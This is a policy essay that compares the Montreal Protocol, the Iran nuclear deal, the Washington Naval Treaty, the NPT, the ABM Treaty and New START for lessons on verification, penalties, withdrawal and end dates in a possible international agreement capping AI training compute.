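In 1998, the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision X/26* recorded Russia's promise to end CFC production by June 2000 and warned that the parties might restrict Russia's CFC trade further if Russia broke it. Russia missed that date too. Its production of ozone-depleting chemicals doubled from 14,196 weighted tonnes in 1998 to 28,975 in 2000, according to the World Bank. Companies may have been building up stocks to sell after they closed.

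The parties did not carry out their threat. Russia ended CFC production on 20 December 2000, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIII/17*, and its data for 2001 confirmed that consumption had stopped too. Russia was almost exactly five years late, the length of the extension it had requested and the parties had declined to grant. The money probably did more than the threats, because it gave the companies a reason to close.

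### The new emissions of CFC-11

The protocol relies on countries' own figures, but scientists can check the world total because CFCs end up in the air. CFC-11 stays there for about 50 years, and natural processes remove about 2% of it each year, according to the Associated Press (2018). Suppose the atmosphere contains 5 million tonnes of CFC-11, of which about 100,000 should disappear in a year. If the total falls by only 40,000, the world must have emitted about 60,000.

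Some CFC-11 emissions were expected, since old refrigerators and foam leak. But Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. They estimated that emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000. Countries were reporting almost no production, so somebody was probably making CFC-11 in secret.

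Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped to locate the source. They recorded peaks of CFC-11 when the wind came from eastern China, and scientists traced the air back using weather models. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This rise accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. The stations could not detect emissions from all of China or from many other regions, so the source of the rest remained uncertain. Campaigners and journalists also found Chinese foam manufacturers that admitted using CFC-11.

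China stepped up inspections and raided illegal producers. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes, or a quarter, between 2018 and 2019, returning to roughly their 2008–12 average. The parties appear to have imposed no penalty.

Ross Salawitch, an atmospheric scientist, told the Associated Press that continued "rogue production" would threaten the ozone layer's recovery. EFCTC, a European industry group, replied that the extra emissions added only about 1% to the chlorine in the upper atmosphere and would not delay recovery significantly.

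Exposing the violation worked within about a year, but scientists took more than five years to notice the change, rule out other causes and publish. That delay was tolerable for the ozone layer, but a secret AI project would probably be finished long before a similar investigation was published.

### How far AI chips resemble CFCs

| Clause | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|
| Limits | National caps on production and consumption of listed chemicals, most of them falling to zero or close to it |
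| Verification | Annual reports; independent measurements of the atmosphere |
| Sanctions | Cautions and suspension of trade rights; trade ban on outsiders |
| Liability | Empty |
| Rollback | No general duty to scrap equipment that already contains CFCs |
| Duration | No end date; a year's notice to leave, after an initial four years |

Chips are easier to control than CFCs in one respect, because even fewer companies make them. The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print their finest patterns. Inspectors could count new chips at a few factories. Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, so it could not easily sign a treaty, but an exception like the protocol's for non-members that comply could allow it to keep trading.

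Unlike CFCs, chips leave nothing in the air that a distant station could measure. A large data centre uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat that satellites can detect. But neither the electricity use nor the heat shows whether the centre is training a frontier model or running an existing one for customers, so inspectors would need access to the site or its chips.

Substitutes are also harder to find for large training runs than for CFCs. Refrigerator owners do not care which gas cools their food, and chemical companies could profit by selling the replacements. A developer barred from a larger training run can still sell its existing models, but nothing else gives it the lead over rivals that it wanted from the larger run. It might turn to better algorithms or training data, which a cap on computing power would not cover. The parties might then have to limit those too, as the Montreal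 Protocol's parties did with HFCs.

The incentives also differ. In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that, even if no other country joined, phasing down CFCs would be worth far more to Americans than it cost, mainly by preventing skin cancer. In the payoff table, the United States would have done better by going slowly, whatever other countries did. Most governments do not see AI this way, so an AI treaty would have to rely more on verification and penalties.

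A trade ban could be one of those penalties. Parties could refuse to sell chips to outsiders or to buy access to outsiders' models. This would hurt a country that depends on imported chips much more than one that makes its own, as China increasingly does. A ban on goods made with an outsider's AI would run into the circuit-board problem, since a customs officer cannot tell which model helped to write a piece of software.

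The adjustment rule could be especially useful for AI, because better algorithms let a developer do more with the same computing power. A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP that was safe one year might be too high the next, and the parties could lower it without waiting for every legislature to ratify the change. The United States and China are unlikely to accept being outvoted on this. An AI treaty could therefore require the consent of every country with a frontier developer, just as the protocol requires separate majorities of developing and industrialised countries.

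## The Iran nuclear deal

The main penalty in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal was automatic, unlike the trade restrictions that the parties to the Montreal Protocol threatened against Russia but did not impose. The deal also capped Iran's nuclear equipment and material, required Iran to undo much of what it had built, and let the limits expire in stages.

Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) on 14 July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. It accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from UN, European and American sanctions. The deal is a political commitment, and the US government later called it a "non-binding political arrangement" in a letter that the United Nations (2020) circulated. But six days after the deal, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) endorsed it and set binding rules for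 lifting and restoring the UN sanctions.

### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one nuclear weapon. Power reactors typically use uranium with less than 5% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while weapons use about 90%. Centrifuges raise the share of uranium-235 by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas (UF6) (Congressional Research Service, *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production*, 2026).

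Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade comes early. Of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. If none of those 7 are lost, centrifuges have to remove about 810 other atoms to reach 3.67% uranium-235, another 180 to reach 60%, and only 4 more to reach 90%, which is weapons grade. A country with a stock of 60% uranium is therefore close to having weapons-grade material.

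Breakout time, the time needed to produce enough material for one weapon, also depends on the number of centrifuges. Starting from natural uranium, that much material takes very roughly 5,000 units of enrichment work, and Iran's first-generation centrifuge, the IR-1, does a little less than one unit a year. The 5,060 machines the deal allowed Iran to use would therefore have needed about a year. Before the deal, Iran's breakout time was two to three months, according to a 2015 overview from the Office of Senator Manchin.

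Breakout estimates leave out the work of building the weapon. They also cover only plants that inspectors already know about, but US officials thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones. A secret plant would have needed a secret supply of uranium and centrifuge rotors, so the deal let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitor Iran's uranium from the ore stage and keep count of its rotors.

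### What Iran gave up, and how fast it could get it back

Iran had to meet the main limits before the sanctions ended. The IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) confirmed on 16 January 2016 that Iran had met them, and sanctions relief began the same day.

| | Before the deal | Under the deal | What Iran would need to reverse the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | About 10,000 kg | At most 300 kg of UF6, enriched to no more than 3.67% | Time to enrich new uranium |
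| Installed centrifuges | More than 19,000 | 6,104: 5,060 enriching uranium at Natanz and 1,044 at Fordow that could not | Months to reinstall stored machines |
| Arak reactor | Unfinished, with its core vessel in place | Core vessel removed and filled with concrete | A new core vessel |

Iran shipped out 25,000 pounds (about 11 tonnes) of enriched uranium, according to the US Department of Energy (2017). The deal let Iran keep 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride (UF6), which contained 202.8 kg of uranium, including about 7.4 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA assumes that a weapon takes about 25 kg of uranium-235, so Iran could not have made one from this stock alone.

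The reactor at Arak could have produced plutonium, the other material used in nuclear weapons. Iran promised to rebuild it to a design that would not produce weapons-grade plutonium, and to send the reactor's spent fuel abroad for as long as it ran.

Iran kept most of its surplus centrifuges in a monitored hall at Natanz. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that this gave Iran a breakout time of 7 to 13 months, or 7 if it reinstalled its stored second-generation centrifuges.

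Iran first exceeded the deal's limits in July 2019, and in March 2022 a US official put its breakout time at as little as one week. State Department officials said that even a return to the limits would leave breakout time below a year, because Iran had learned to run better centrifuges. Sealing machines does not remove the experience engineers have gained, and AI researchers would likewise keep theirs under an agreement.

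The deal gave inspectors daily access to Natanz on request. If they suspected secret work elsewhere, Iran had 14 days to satisfy them. If it did not, the Joint Commission had a week to decide what Iran must do, and Iran then had three days to do it. The seven governments and the European Union each had a vote on the commission, and five votes were enough, so the Europeans and Americans could together overrule Iran, Russia and China.

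### How snapback worked

A resolution imposing UN sanctions needs nine of the Security Council's 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. Russia or China could therefore have protected Iran from new sanctions. Resolution 2231 avoided this by making the Council vote on continued relief:

1. A government in the deal complains to the Joint Commission. The commission, foreign ministers and an advisory board have up to 35 days in all to settle the matter, unless the parties agree to take longer.
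2. If the government is still dissatisfied, it can notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance".
3. The Council has 30 days to adopt a resolution that keeps the sanctions lifted. If nobody proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
4. If the Council does not adopt it, the old sanctions return at midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.

France, the United Kingdom and the United States could each start the process of restoring UN sanctions on Iran and then veto the resolution to continue sanctions relief, as the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran* explains. Russia and China could not block the return of sanctions, because a veto could only defeat that resolution.

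An AI agreement could use the same method for chip sales, which would stop after a complaint unless the parties voted to continue them.

Snapback was too severe for small breaches. Iran was allowed 130 tonnes of heavy water, which reactors like Arak use. In November 2016 it had 130.1 tonnes, according to the IAEA (2016). Nobody was going to restore every UN sanction because of an extra 100 kilograms, especially as Iran had said it would treat snapback as grounds to stop complying. The IAEA's head raised the matter with Iran, which then exported some of its heavy water.

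### When the limits were due to end

The nuclear limits ran from January 2016, when the deal took full effect, and the main UN deadlines from October 2015.

| Date | What was due to end or loosen |
|---|---|
| October 2020 | UN restrictions on conventional arms sales to and from Iran |
| October 2023 | UN restrictions on missile-related exports to Iran; further European sanctions |
| January 2024 | Iran could start building two types of advanced centrifuge, up to 200 of each a year, without rotors |
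| October 2025 | Resolution 2231, including snapback |
| January 2026 | The cap of 5,060 centrifuges and many limits on research |
| January 2031 | The 3.67% and 300 kg limits; the bans on enriching at Fordow and separating plutonium |
| January 2036 | Monitoring of centrifuge rotors |
| January 2041 | Monitoring of uranium ore |

The European sanctions due to end in 2023 could have ended earlier if the IAEA had concluded that all nuclear material in Iran was in peaceful use. Iran's promise never to seek nuclear weapons and its separate obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty had no end date.

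Snapback was due to expire more than five years before the limits on enrichment level and stockpile. If Iran had exceeded those limits in 2028, the other governments would have needed a new sanctions resolution, which Russia or China could have vetoed.

### From compliance to snapback

Inspectors found Iran within the main limits while the United States remained in the deal, apart from small excesses of heavy water. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran could not use snapback in response, because it only restored sanctions against Iran. Iran waited about a year and then began to exceed the limits, arguing that the remaining parties had not preserved the deal's benefits.

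In August 2020 the United States tried to trigger snapback. It argued that Resolution 2231 still named it as a participant, even though it had left the political deal. The remaining parties and the Council's president disagreed, and the UN Secretary-General took no action, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and 2025 UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026). The Biden administration dropped the claim in February 2021. An automatic penalty depends on others accepting that it was triggered by a party entitled to do so.

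That same month, Iran stopped allowing the additional inspections under the deal. It later enriched uranium to 60% and built a stockpile nearly 50 times the limit, according to IAEA findings in the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025). The stockpile included about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which contains roughly 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for about ten weapons after further enrichment. In May 2025, US military intelligence estimated breakout time at "probably less than one week".

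The following month, the IAEA found Iran in violation of its safeguards obligations, Israel attacked Iran, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Neither the IAEA nor US intelligence had reported evidence that Iran was building a weapon at the time.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered snapback on 28 August 2025. The clause was due to lapse on 18 October and the process took 30 days, so they had only three weeks left to start it. The resolution to continue sanctions relief failed on 19 September with four votes in favour. A week later the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to postpone the deadline to April 2026, and the sanctions returned at the end of 27 September.

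### Did the deal's end date take effect?

China, Iran and Russia maintain that snapback was invalid and that Resolution 2231 ended on 18 October 2025. Under its text, the resolution would end on that date unless the old sanctions had already returned, so the dispute depends on whether the European notice was valid.

The three opponents argue that the Europeans had not completed the deal's dispute procedure and had broken their own commitments. The Europeans had, for instance, kept sanctions that were due to end in October 2023. The Europeans reply that they started the dispute procedure in January 2020 and that Iran's breaches entitled them to act. According to Security Council Report (2025), they consider that only the parts of the resolution that suspended sanctions have expired.

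The resolution's wording favours the Europeans. A participant only had to notify the Council of an issue that it "believes" is significant non-performance, and the resolution "encourages" governments to use the dispute procedure first but does not require it. The objection about the Europeans' own conduct is more serious, since a party that breaks an agreement cannot always rely on it against others. No court has ruled on either point.

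Russia and China could not veto the return of sanctions, but they can obstruct enforcement. *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (Kossaify, 2026) reports that the committee overseeing the sanctions was not functioning. On 17 September 2026, the two countries vetoed an American draft to extend UN monitoring, although 11 members supported it (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*). The United States has accused Russia of supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026 in violation of the restored restrictions (VOA). A snapback clause for AI would also need to secure the monitoring body in advance.

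### The position in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and a ceasefire followed on 8 April. On 18 June, Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum that gave them 60 days to agree on Iran's nuclear programme and the removal of sanctions, but they missed the deadline. Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) reports that on 5 December Iran's foreign minister still offered talks based on the memorandum, while an Iranian naval commander vowed to break an American blockade.

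Naharnet's *Full text of US-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026) reproduces the version that US officials read to reporters. In that version, Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision. Diluted uranium that stays in Iran is easier to enrich again than uranium in another country, but Iran now refuses to send its stock abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. By the US officials' account, Iran also signed a US commitment to end the UN sanctions as part of a final deal, although Iran says those sanctions no longer exist.

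Inspectors have had no access to the bombed sites since June 2025. The IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 on 9 September 2026 to report Iran to the Security Council, where Russia and China make action unlikely, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). American and Iranian officials have said that Iran has not resumed enrichment. But the IAEA cannot verify the location of the uranium enriched to 60%, which it believes is still in Iran.

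### Abandoned too early, or unsound from the start?

| Clause | Iran nuclear deal |
|---|---|
| Limits | Caps on enrichment level, stockpile and centrifuges |
| Verification | Continuous monitoring; a 24-day procedure for access to suspected sites |
| Sanctions | Snapback against Iran; no equivalent against the other parties |
| Liability | Empty |
| Rollback | Uranium exported or diluted, centrifuges stored, reactor core disabled |
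| Duration | Staged end dates from 2020 to 2041; no notice period for leaving |

The deal's defenders can point out that Iran largely kept to the limits while the United States was in the deal, and exceeded them only after the United States left. The caps on enrichment level, stockpile and centrifuges would all still have applied in May 2025, so Iran could not have reached a breakout time of under a week without breaking the deal.

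Critics object to what the deal would have allowed later. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that opposed the deal, argues in *Iran's Nuclear Enrichment Progress* that the agreement permitted "a massive future expansion" of enrichment. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Iran Deal* says restrictions would gradually lift until Iran had a large nuclear industry, in the hope that Iran would not misuse it. On this view, Iran could comply, receive sanctions relief and legally shorten its breakout time once the caps expired.

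The evidence supports the deal's defenders for the years when it was in full operation. The critics are right that breakout time would have begun to shrink in 2026, although the stockpile and enrichment limits would have slowed this until 2031. No one can know whether the parties would have agreed on new limits by then, because the United States left before any nuclear limit had expired.

FDD also argues that the airstrikes set Iran back more than diplomacy ever did. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants known to be operating. But according to the Miami Herald, US intelligence estimated that Iran needed three to six months to build a bomb before the June 2025 strikes and still only about nine months to a year after them. The strikes also left inspectors unable to account for material that Iran would not have had under the deal.

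Longer-lasting limits on Iran's nuclear program would not have kept the United States in the deal. A notice period for withdrawal could have given the other parties time to negotiate before American sanctions returned. The deal also let Iran respond to restored sanctions by ceasing to comply "in whole or in part", without specifying how far it could go. A fixed scale of permitted responses might have let Iran take a certain number of centrifuges out of storage while still capping enrichment at 3.67%.

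## Arms limits and their end dates

The Iran deal's limits were due to expire in stages, but four older arms treaties had different terms. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was to last until at least the end of 1936 and would end only if a party gave notice. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 set a date for its members to decide how long to keep it. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 had no end date, and New START, which Russia and the United States signed in 2010, had a fixed term. Only the NPT is still in force.

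### Battleships until 1936

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were competing to build battleships at great expense. In February 1922 they signed a naval treaty with France and Italy. The treaty capped the total weight of each navy's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and of its aircraft carriers (UK Foreign Office, *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States*, 1924).

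| | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Japan's total tonnage limit was 60% of the American limit, although its navy had wanted 70%. In exchange, the United States and Britain promised not to build new bases or fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, which would have made it harder for their fleets to fight near Japan.

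The treaty also required the United States to dispose of 28 listed ships, 13 of them unfinished, though the US Navy could complete two of the unfinished ones as aircraft carriers. Each navy had six months to remove the guns and other fighting equipment from ships due for disposal, then another year to sink them or break them up, though it could instead use one at a time for target practice.

Each navy had to report the size of a replacement ship and the date work on it began. The treaty provided for no inspections or penalties. Rivals could easily see that a battleship was being built, but they could not weigh it, and some Italian and Japanese cruisers were well over the weight limit for their class.

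That limit for cruisers was 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but a navy could build as many as it liked. All five navies soon built cruisers up to both limits. A conference in Geneva failed to cap the totals in 1927, and the United States, Britain and Japan agreed on caps only in 1930, in a treaty signed in London. A cap on the size of AI training runs could have a similar effect. Developers might train many models just below it and use their remaining computing power to run those models longer on each problem.

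Any party could end the Washington treaty for all five parties by giving two years' notice, without having to explain why. The notice could not take effect before 31 December 1936, and the treaty would continue if nobody gave notice. UK Parliament's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States*, a database entry, dates Japan's notice to 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty on the earliest possible date.

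Japan wanted parity with Britain and the United States in total tonnage, according to The World War II Multimedia Database. The U.S. State Department's *Statement by the Secretary of State* (1934) replied that countries with different defensive needs should not all have equal armaments, and noted that two years remained for negotiation. But Japan walked out of the next naval conference in January 1936, and American and British leaders did not warn of the danger because they were sure they could win an arms race, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

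Most of the London treaty, which had also extended a ban on starting new battleships, expired on 31 December 1936, the same day as the Washington treaty, according to the text held by the National Library of New Zealand. British shipyards began building two battleships the next day. Japanese designers had been working since 1934 on the Yamato, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns, and its construction began in November 1937. The ban covered construction but not design, so neither government had broken it by preparing.

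### The "extraordinary events" clause

Since the partial nuclear test ban of 1963, most arms control treaties have included a standard withdrawal clause. Under New START, as reproduced in NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, a party may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have endangered its "supreme interests". It must describe those events in its notice and then wait three months. The NPT also requires three months' notice, to the UN Security Council as well as the other members, while the ABM Treaty required six months.

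The condition is less strict than it sounds, because the state that wants to leave decides for itself whether events are serious enough. Other parties can dispute its reasons, but the clause gives them no way to stop it from leaving. The clause is also easier to use than the general rule on changed circumstances, which covers only changes that the parties did not foresee. A state in an AI treaty with this clause could cite a rival's breakthrough even if the negotiators had discussed that danger.

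The clause provides a delay and a public explanation. The delay helps the other parties only if it is long compared with the time a departing state needs to take advantage of leaving. A battleship took about four years to build, so two years' notice under the naval treaty was substantial. The four months' notice that Finke proposes for an AI agreement follows the same logic.

### A treaty without an end date

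The ABM Treaty limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. If one side could shoot down most incoming missiles, the other might build more missiles or fear a surprise attack. The treaty at first allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site.

The parties to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty checked on each other mainly with satellites. In 1983, American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, far inland, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government denied a breach until 1989, then admitted it and dismantled the radar. The treaty set no penalty for a breach, but the United States refused to conclude a new agreement on nuclear missiles while the radar stood.

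On 13 December 2001, President George W. Bush gave Russia six months' notice that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. He argued that the treaty hindered the country from defending itself against "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks" (quoted in Finke). President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but did not treat it as a breach. Thirty-two members of the US House of Representatives sued, arguing that Bush needed the consent of Congress, but a judge dismissed their case. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, and work on missile interceptor silos in Alaska began within days.

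The American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 was lawful but had consequences. The next day, Russia said it was no longer bound by START II, a treaty that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles but had never taken effect. In 2018 Putin presented new nuclear weapons, some designed to evade missile defences, and described them as a response to the American withdrawal.

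### How the NPT became permanent

Under the NPT, five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 could keep them for the time being, and all other members promised not to acquire any. In return, the five promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith, and all members would have access to peaceful nuclear technology.

The American and Soviet drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had no end date. Italy and West Germany were among the countries that objected to permanently giving up a weapon that others kept. As a compromise, a conference 25 years after the treaty took effect would decide, by a majority of members, whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The text did not give the conference the option of letting the treaty lapse.

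By the time the members met in New York in 1995, more than 100 of the 178 had sponsored a proposal to make the treaty permanent, which was enough to win a vote. But the nuclear powers did not want to override a large minority. The conference therefore adopted the extension without a vote, as part of a package of other promises:

| What the members agreed in 1995 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Complete a treaty banning all nuclear tests by 1996 | States adopted one in 1996, but it has never taken effect |
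| Negotiate a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons | Negotiators have never produced a treaty |
| Work towards a Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction | No such zone exists |
| Review the treaty more thoroughly every five years | The conferences in 2015 and 2022 ended without agreement |

The extension did not depend on any of these promises, so it remained in force when the nuclear powers failed to keep them. Countries without nuclear weapons had used the date to bargain, and they could not do so again. Renewals every 25 years would have kept up the pressure for disarmament, but they would also have encouraged governments to keep open the option of building a bomb in case the treaty's next term was short.

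### North Korea leaves, or doesn't

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In March 1993, after the IAEA demanded access to two suspected nuclear waste sites, it gave notice of withdrawal. It suspended the notice in June, one day before the three-month notice period ended. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would lift the suspension and leave the treaty the next day, because only one day of the notice period remained. Finke reports that North Korea blamed hostile American policy and an IAEA resolution for its withdrawal.

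Many members do not recognise the withdrawal. The NPT has no rule that lets a state pause its notice period and resume it ten years later, so in their view North Korea needed to give a new three-month notice. They also object that a country already in breach should not be able to escape its obligations by leaving. The members have never settled the question. At a meeting in 2003, the chair kept North Korea's nameplate in his own custody so that the meeting did not have to decide whether North Korea was still a member.

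The dispute over notice made little practical difference. A fresh notice in January 2003 would have run out in April, more than three years before North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The Security Council then demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal and imposed sanctions, but North Korea kept its weapons.

The case shows a danger in treaties that offer members technology. A country can build up a civilian nuclear industry as a member, then use the skills and equipment for weapons after it leaves. A state that received AI chips for joining an AI agreement could do something similar, unless the agreement required it to return them or let the supplier disable them.

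### New START's limits and inspections

New START limited the long-range nuclear forces of Russia and the United States. Each could have up to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 missile launchers and bombers, deployed or not. They had seven years to make the reductions. Both had done so by 5 February 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020).

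The treaty counted the warheads actually on board each deployed missile. A bomber counted as one warhead, however many bombs or missiles it could carry, so the official total could be well below the real one. The treaty did not count warheads in storage, as the Russian news agency TASS notes. Each side could therefore keep spare warheads to load onto its missiles later.

Verification combined three methods:

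- Data: each side declared the number, type and location of its weapons and notified the other of changes.
- Inspections: each side could make up to 18 visits a year. If Russia declared that a missile carried four warheads, American inspectors could choose that missile and check.
- Satellites: neither side could interfere with the other's satellites or conceal its weapons in ways that would defeat them.

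Under the treaty, if either party thought a new kind of strategic weapon was emerging, it could raise the matter in a joint commission, but the commission could not impose a limit.

### How New START ended

New START's ten-year term was due to end on 5 February 2021. Two days before that deadline, and two weeks after President Biden took office, the United States and Russia extended the treaty to 5 February 2026. According to *U.S. Extends New START Nuclear Treaty With Russia as Rifts Rise* (Tandon, 2021), this was the longest extension the treaty allowed. The parties could extend it only once. A longer term would have required an amendment and a two-thirds vote in the US Senate.

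Inspections under New START never resumed after the pandemic interrupted them in 2020. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty on 21 February 2023, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but promised to keep to the caps. The *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) attributes the suspension partly to an "unsatisfactory state of affairs" in carrying out parts of the treaty. New START has no suspension clause, and the United States called the suspension legally invalid. It then withheld its own data as a countermeasure.

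The caps largely held for the three years that remained. The US government thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. But it had "high confidence" that there was no large-scale violation, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. Each side knew that the other could respond to a violation by loading spare warheads, which may have mattered more than the treaty's legal status.

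In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's caps for another year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. President Trump said this "sounds like a good idea to me", but his government apparently did not respond before the deadline, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. On the day the treaty expired, he rejected an extension and called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty", as Bloomberg Government's *Trump Calls for Arms Treaty With Russia as New START Expires* (2026) reports. His officials argued that a treaty with Russia alone no longer made sense when the United States faced several nuclear powers. China, whose arsenal is growing, has long refused to join because it says it has far fewer weapons than the United States and Russia.

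Since then, each side has made its restraint depend on the other's. Six days after the expiry, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would respect the caps as long as the United States did (PBS's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*). An American official indicated that the United States would expand its forces only "if directed by the President" (Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*). Neither government appears to have announced an increase, but satellites cannot count the warheads inside a missile. Analysts quoted in SAN's *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* expect that each side could add hundreds of warheads within a few years.

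Negotiations on a replacement have not begun. In September 2026, the Kremlin complained that they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). On 19 November, Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, and the three announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their declaration gave no timetable and did not mention a treaty to reduce arsenals (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

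The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found one possible sign of movement in Xi's not repeating China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate. But Trump said that morning that China wanted the United States to give up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing to do". The next day, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov saw no grounds for saying that formal talks would begin, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026).

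### What a fixed term buys, and what it costs

| Clause | Washington Naval Treaty | NPT | ABM Treaty | New START |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | Tonnage and gun sizes | No new nuclear-armed states | Missile defence sites and interceptors | Deployed warheads, missiles and bombers |
| Verification | Reports on new ships | IAEA inspections in states without nuclear weapons | Satellites | Data, inspections and satellites |
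| Sanctions | Empty | Empty; the Security Council can act | Empty | Empty |
| Liability | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Rollback | Navies scrap surplus ships | Disarmament talks without a deadline | Each side dismantles banned systems | Each side removes surplus weapons from service |
| Duration | At least to the end of 1936; two years' notice | 25 years, then indefinite; three months' notice | Indefinite; six months' notice | Ten years plus five; three months' notice |

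A fixed term can make a treaty easier to sign, because a government that dislikes a limit knows it will have a chance to escape it. The clearest evidence is the NPT, whose drafters gave up permanence to satisfy reluctant countries. An end date may also have made it easier for Japan to accept a limit of 60% of American tonnage.

The drawback of an end date is that parties can prepare for it. Britain and Japan were both designing battleships before the naval limits lapsed. The end of New START has not produced a comparable rush so far, probably because neither side gains much by loading warheads a few weeks before the other. An AI developer could gain more by stockpiling chips and data for a much larger training run. Finke suggests that an agreement might have to restrict such preparations too, which would make it harder to enforce.

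A treaty without an end date avoids this problem but cannot stop a government from leaving. The ABM Treaty lasted 30 years, longer than the naval treaty or New START, but four cases are too few to show that its unlimited term was the reason. In each case, a government left or let the treaty lapse when it wanted something the treaty did not allow or provide: a larger fleet, missile defences, nuclear weapons or limits on China.

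What happens to a treaty when nobody acts deserves more attention than the length of its term. To leave the ABM Treaty, Bush had to send a notice, give reasons and wait six months, whereas Trump could let New START end by leaving an offer unanswered. Under the Washington Naval Treaty's rule, New START would have continued until one side gave notice, so a distracted or divided government could not have ended it by accident.

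Finke recommends a five-year AI agreement in which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties cannot agree on those conditions within the five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. An extension would need the parties' consent, so a country that wanted to race could reject every proposal and wait for the limits to lapse. If the limits instead continued until a party gave notice of withdrawal, that country would have to announce that it was leaving, and the others would have four months to respond.

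## What studies of many treaties found

The four arms treaties differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show which clauses make a treaty work. Political scientists and lawyers have instead collected hundreds or thousands of agreements and looked for patterns in how states write, keep and leave them.

### Do treaties achieve their aims?

The broadest review, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. Its lead author, Steven Hoffman, writes for Democracy Without Borders that his team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that estimated a treaty's effects statistically.

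The treaties fell into six fields: the environment, human rights, humanitarian law, maritime affairs, security, and trade and finance. Only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, report that enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, were the only design choice that seemed able to make treaties more effective. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency rules showed no link to effectiveness.

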